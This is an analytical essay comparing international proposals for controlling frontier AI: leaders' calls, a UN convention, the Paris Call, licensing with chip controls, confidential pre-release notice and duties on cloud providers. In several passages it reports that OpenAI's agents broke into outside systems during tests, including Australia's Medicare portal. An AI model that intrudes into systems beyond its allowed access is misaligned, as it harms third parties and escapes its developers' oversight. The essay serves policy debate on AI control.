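Governments produced several broader texts in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems. On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at the launch, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

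The text proposes that companies develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access. It also proposes that governments coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and that UN members explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

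The first request is unusual because it is addressed directly to companies. But nobody has made the testing mandatory, and the leaders who signed the call have not promised to do so. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody.

The same article lists the United States, China, Britain and France as absent. So none of the three home states of frontier developers signed at the launch. But the Commission did, and it can enforce the AI Act against the French developer Mistral.

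Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and does not oblige them to accept the same inspections. A similar exemption in AI would cover the states with the most advanced technology, which are the ones that most need inspecting.

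### Singapore's convention and Britain's compact

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. States usually put general aims and a standing forum into a framework convention and add firm obligations later, in protocols, as they did to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 made states cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals, which meant regulating the companies that made them. The protocol also restricted trade in those chemicals with states that didn't join.

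Singapore's plan is still at the first of these stages. According to Biometric Update, Balakrishnan looked to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. He named mistrust between countries as the main obstacle and suggested they start with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to open negotiations.

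The effectiveness of such a convention would depend on whether states accepted model evaluations carried out in other states. If they did not, a developer might have to repeat its tests in dozens of countries. It would also depend on whether an international body could enforce the rules itself or would have to leave that to national governments.

Britain plans to work through the G20, a forum of large economies that it will chair in 2027. The prime minister's office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, covering disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. All three home states are G20 members, so they would take part in the talks. But the G20 has no power to make law, and it works by consensus, so any of the three could weaken the text.

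Meanwhile, Britain has been building smaller arrangements. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) describes plans for the two governments to develop compatible standards, share sensitive reports and coordinate some model evaluations. Neither country is home to any of the seven frontier developers, so both will still need those companies' permission to test their models before release.

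### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security differs from the other texts because companies signed it alongside governments. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants, many of them by video. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists six states as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

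Three of the seven frontier developers have therefore signed, but Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and the American and Chinese governments have not. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and the British and Japanese leaders joined the meeting, but none of their countries is on the list of signatories in dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken*. That report also notes that no EU officials appeared among the participants, although the EU has the strongest law on the subject.

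The text gives each side its own tasks. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) has the fullest account of them:

- Developers will publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, set up ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal supervision.
- Policymakers will clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
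- Governments plan secure channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of reprisal.
- Everyone will work on a common framework for evaluations, publish the results that are not sensitive in a shared public repository, and improve early warnings of serious incidents.

Some of these proposals would fill gaps. California's whistleblower law does not protect employees who talk to outside evaluators, and a confidential government channel might give them a safer route. A promise to clarify who is responsible for cross-border damage comes closer than anything else in these texts to addressing the problem Australia faced after the Medicare intrusion. The promise to interrupt models would have helped Australia less, because OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until weeks later.

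The French communiqué gives no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology researcher at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he did not object to the contents, but that they would never work without regulators to follow them up. He is probably right about a company under commercial pressure. Still, the division of tasks between states and developers would be a usable first draft of a treaty in which states promised to make the developers' tasks compulsory.

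### Licences, an international agency and chips

The most complete design, which predates all of these texts, is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). It relies on control of compute, and three of its parts fit together.

The first is a national licensing system, which would be built up in steps. A developer would first tell its government about any planned training run above a threshold, which Belfield puts at 10^26 operations and expects to rise. Later, it would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plants do. Eventually, a regulator would approve or refuse the run. The regulator would decide separately whether to allow the model's release after independent tests, and could ask for more safeguards first.

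An International AI Agency would then monitor these national systems, checking whether each state's rules met common standards and, in time, inspecting data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also spread the technology's benefits, to give states without developers a reason to join.

A Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on the rest. A state whose rules the agency had not certified could not import the most advanced AI chips. Members would track chips through a registry of unique identifiers, with random audits to catch smuggling. This would make staying out more expensive than joining. (Belfield's fourth institution, a joint frontier project of the United States and its allies, would replace some private development and not regulate it.)

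Audits could be fairly effective inside a known data centre. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that is busy with other work cannot answer in time. Suppose an operator declares that 100,000 chips are idle but is secretly training a model on 10,000 of them. Each challenge has a 10% chance of reaching a busy chip, so 30 challenges would catch the operator about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). The auditor would learn that the chips were in use, but not what they were being used for.

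Belfield's case for a chip regime rests on how few companies make the technology. Each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

Belfield's plan is weaker than it was in 2024. Belfield wanted to build on reporting duties in a US executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The plan also assumes that more capable models will need ever more training compute. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make the plan much less attractive. A compute threshold for the main training run may also miss gains from later training and better tools.

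Another weakness of the chip sanction is that it would be strongest against states that have no frontier developer. American companies design most of the advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them. If the United States did not join, the members would have to persuade Taiwan to cut off its most important military backer, which Taiwan would be very unlikely to do. The plan therefore needs the United States to join first. The sanction would also have less effect on China, which is already under American chip controls and is developing its own chips.

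### Limits that an inspector can check

Law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that are open to verification, reporting and independent audit.

Rules about a developer's process are probably the important part of these proposals, because compliance with them is easier to check. An agreement that no model may help to make a pathogen is hard to check, because testers can miss an ability that a better prompt would reveal. An inspector can more easily find out whether the developer tested the model before staff began using it, whether a test environment was connected to the open internet, and whether the developer waited the required number of days before release. These checks depend on logs that the model cannot alter.

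A company can follow every one of these rules and still release something dangerous. A 30-day wait, for example, helps only if someone competent uses it to check for dangers. But a state that has promised to enforce procedures can at least show other states that it has enforced them. When states distrust each other, that may be more useful than a stricter promise nobody can check.

### Confidential notice before release

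Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia proposes something much lighter than a licence. In a paper dated 16 November and summarised by Biometric Update, Fusco argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat to everyone else before any crime or reportable incident has happened, so laws that apply only after an incident come too late.

Under Fusco's scheme, a developer would notify a regulator in confidence, assess the risk, reduce it and, where necessary, give different users different levels of access. These duties would apply only when a model had serious cyber capability and exposure to it was foreseeable. The developer would assess the model as customers will use it, with its tools and permissions, and repeat the assessment after an update or a safeguard failure. Evaluators would have to disclose conflicts of interest and keep secret any details that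 could help attackers.

The two conditions exempt most small developers. They also cover existing models that are updated with better tools and more time, which a rule based on training compute would miss. Because the notice is confidential, a developer can inform the state of a weakness without revealing it to criminals.

Because the notice is confidential, other affected states would not hear about it. The regulator that receives it belongs to one government, whose intelligence service may want to use the capability before anyone repairs the flaws. To link the scheme to duties between states, a treaty would have to say when the regulator must warn other states and how much it must tell them.

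### Cloud providers as a point of control

Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* identifies the companies that rent out computing power as those that could carry out a state's duty of due diligence in practice. They can identify their customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and cut off access. A state would meet part of its duty by regulating these companies. Luo does not claim that international law binds the companies themselves.

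A provider's duties would depend on how likely and serious the harm was, what the provider knew, and how much control it had over the customer's work. It might have to check a customer's identity, report defined kinds of high-risk activity, or suspend an account. Luo is mainly concerned with influence campaigns, surveillance and cyber operations that are individually too small to count as a use of force but add up to pressure on another state.

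This approach covers some cases that rules for developers miss. If criminals rent servers in Singapore to run an open-weight model from China, Singapore can act against their account without help from the developer or its home state. The approach would help much less with large developers that own their data centres, because the developer and the provider are then the same company. It probably would not have stopped the Medicare intrusion either, because OpenAI's test would have looked to a provider like ordinary work by a well-known customer.

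The legal foundation is also disputed, since the United States does not accept a general duty of due diligence in cyberspace. The dispute matters less than it might, because a state can regulate its cloud providers even if international law does not require it to.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who checks | After a breach | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify; companies as each state decides | AI activity that could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | States report to one another | Negotiation | No duties |
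| Paris Call | Nobody in law; states and companies make promises | Work on advanced models, and serious incidents | Independent experts, on terms still to be agreed | No stated consequence | Can sign later |
| Licences with chip controls | States, which then license developers | A large planned training run, then release | National regulators, under an international agency | Refused licence; the state loses chip imports | No advanced chips |
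| Confidential notice | Developers, through national law | Serious cyber capability and foreseeable exposure | A regulator and outside evaluators | Penalties set by national law | Reached only if they sell in a state with the rule |
| Duties on cloud providers | Providers, through national law | Signs of risk in a customer's work | The provider, under state supervision | Suspended account; penalties for the provider | Reached if they rent computers in a state with the rule |

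### A week before release

Suppose that a week before a model's planned release, the developer's testers discover that it can shut down hospital networks without human help. The developer is in state N, which has joined none of these arrangements. State S, which has hundreds of hospitals, has joined all of them.

**Licences with chip controls.** If N had been a member, its regulator could have refused the release. Because N is not a member, chip controls should have kept it from getting the chips to train the model, but the developer may have bought them before the agreement or used chips made in N. The international agency cannot enter N's data centres. S and its partners can deny N chips for its next model, but that would not help the hospitals on Monday. The threat might still make the developer wait if it needs those chips badly enough.

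N has no regulator to notify, but S could demand confidential notice from any developer that sells to customers in S, much as the EU requires a risk assessment from foreign developers. The developer would then have to tell S what it had found or leave S out of the launch. Notice would give hospitals up to a week to prepare, but if the developer left S out, attackers elsewhere could still use the model against S.

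**Duties on cloud providers.** If the developer rents servers in S, S can order the provider to keep the model off them, but only once S knows the model is dangerous. The provider would not discover this on its own, because preparing to launch a dangerous model looks much like preparing to launch a safe one. If the developer has enough servers in N, the order only slows the developer down.

The developer can sign a commitment even if N does not, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they signed the Paris Call without their government. After signing, it should publish the risks it knows about, but it could still release the model the same day without breaking its commitment.

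All of this depends on the developer keeping the model on its own servers and being able to withdraw it later. Once the developer publishes the parameters, S has no remedy that would do much.

In every version, S has its best chance if it hears about the capability during the week. An agreement could include an emergency contact that accepts warnings from companies and employees in any country, member or not, and passes them to the people who defend hospitals. This would cost little and need no inspectors. N could still forbid its developer to use the contact, for example by classifying the test results, and an employee who called anyway would take a serious personal risk.

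### Entrenching today's leaders

Pre-release rules could protect large developers from competition. If a safety case cost $5 million, it would equal 0.25% of the cost of a $2 billion training run, but half the budget of a company with $10 million. Biometric Update also warns that broad requirements would delay legitimate security research.

Belfield replies that a high compute threshold exempts small companies, since only a few firms can afford a frontier training run, and they plan such runs carefully anyway. Fusco would get a similar result by requiring both capability and exposure. These are good answers as long as somebody keeps the thresholds up to date. If nobody raises the European threshold, it is likely to cover far more than frontier models by 2030.

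The objection is stronger for states than for companies. A chip agreement would let the countries that control the supply decide who else may develop frontier AI. Non-nuclear states accepted a comparable inequality in the NPT, partly because they were promised help with civilian nuclear power and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament. Many of them feel that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise on disarmament. They would presumably want a firmer commitment this time, such as guaranteed access to frontier models, before agreeing to limits on their own industries.

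### Sovereignty

On 22 September, the day after Stubb and Støre launched their call, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Milder versions of this view are common. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, for example, supported technical cooperation after the Paris meeting but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways.

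The usual answer is that governments also lose control when they don't cooperate. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that the most serious risks cross borders, so governments may be unable to protect their citizens unless they work with others. Australia's full authority over its Medicare portal did not keep an American agent out.

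That argument is persuasive for Australia but less so for the United States, which can act alone against most leading developers. A better argument for the United States is that it can't inspect a Chinese developer without offering something in return. An implementing duty would also leave enforcement with American officials and courts, as the chemical weapons treaty does.

The American and Chinese governments may prefer to deal with each other directly. Their senior officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A bilateral agreement would cover the home states of six of the seven frontier developers and need only two signatures. Other countries would benefit from any careful testing the agreement required, but they would have no say in it and no right to a warning.

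### Delay

UN officials openly acknowledge that a treaty would be difficult. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, thought binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the present political climate.

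Some campaigners think governments should enforce the laws they have instead of pursuing a worldwide agreement. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that such an agreement would take years, while companies carried on undisturbed. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

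Enforcing current law is sensible and does not compete with negotiating a treaty. But Spielkamp's approach would be harder than he implies, because existing hacking offences are a poor fit for an agent's unplanned intrusion, and neither the EU nor the United States has much incentive to prosecute on behalf of a hospital in Nairobi.

Technical standards could come sooner. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models in March 2025, and a Chinese state-backed academy is leading work to turn it into a shared testing system. Common tests would make it easier for one state to accept another's results, but they would also give influence to whoever designs them. A standard also cannot require developers to take the tests.

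Rice and Lindsey Curtet, drawing on two decades of cyber diplomacy, suggest checking whether existing arrangements can be adapted before creating new ones. They also recommend expiry dates and mandatory reviews so that rules do not outlast the technology they were written for. Their advice to build on cyber norms is now less useful in one respect, because they had in mind people who misuse AI, not AI agents that break into systems during a developer's own tests.

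Narrow treaties can also be agreed quickly. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union at first told its neighbours nothing. Five months later, states adopted a convention that obliges them to notify others of nuclear accidents that could cause harm across borders, including accidents at private plants. It took effect that October, and the Soviet Union was among the first to sign. It helped that an existing agency, the IAEA, could host the talks and pass on the warnings.

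An AI version could require each home state to make its developers report serious incidents within 72 hours, and to forward these reports to any affected state without delay.
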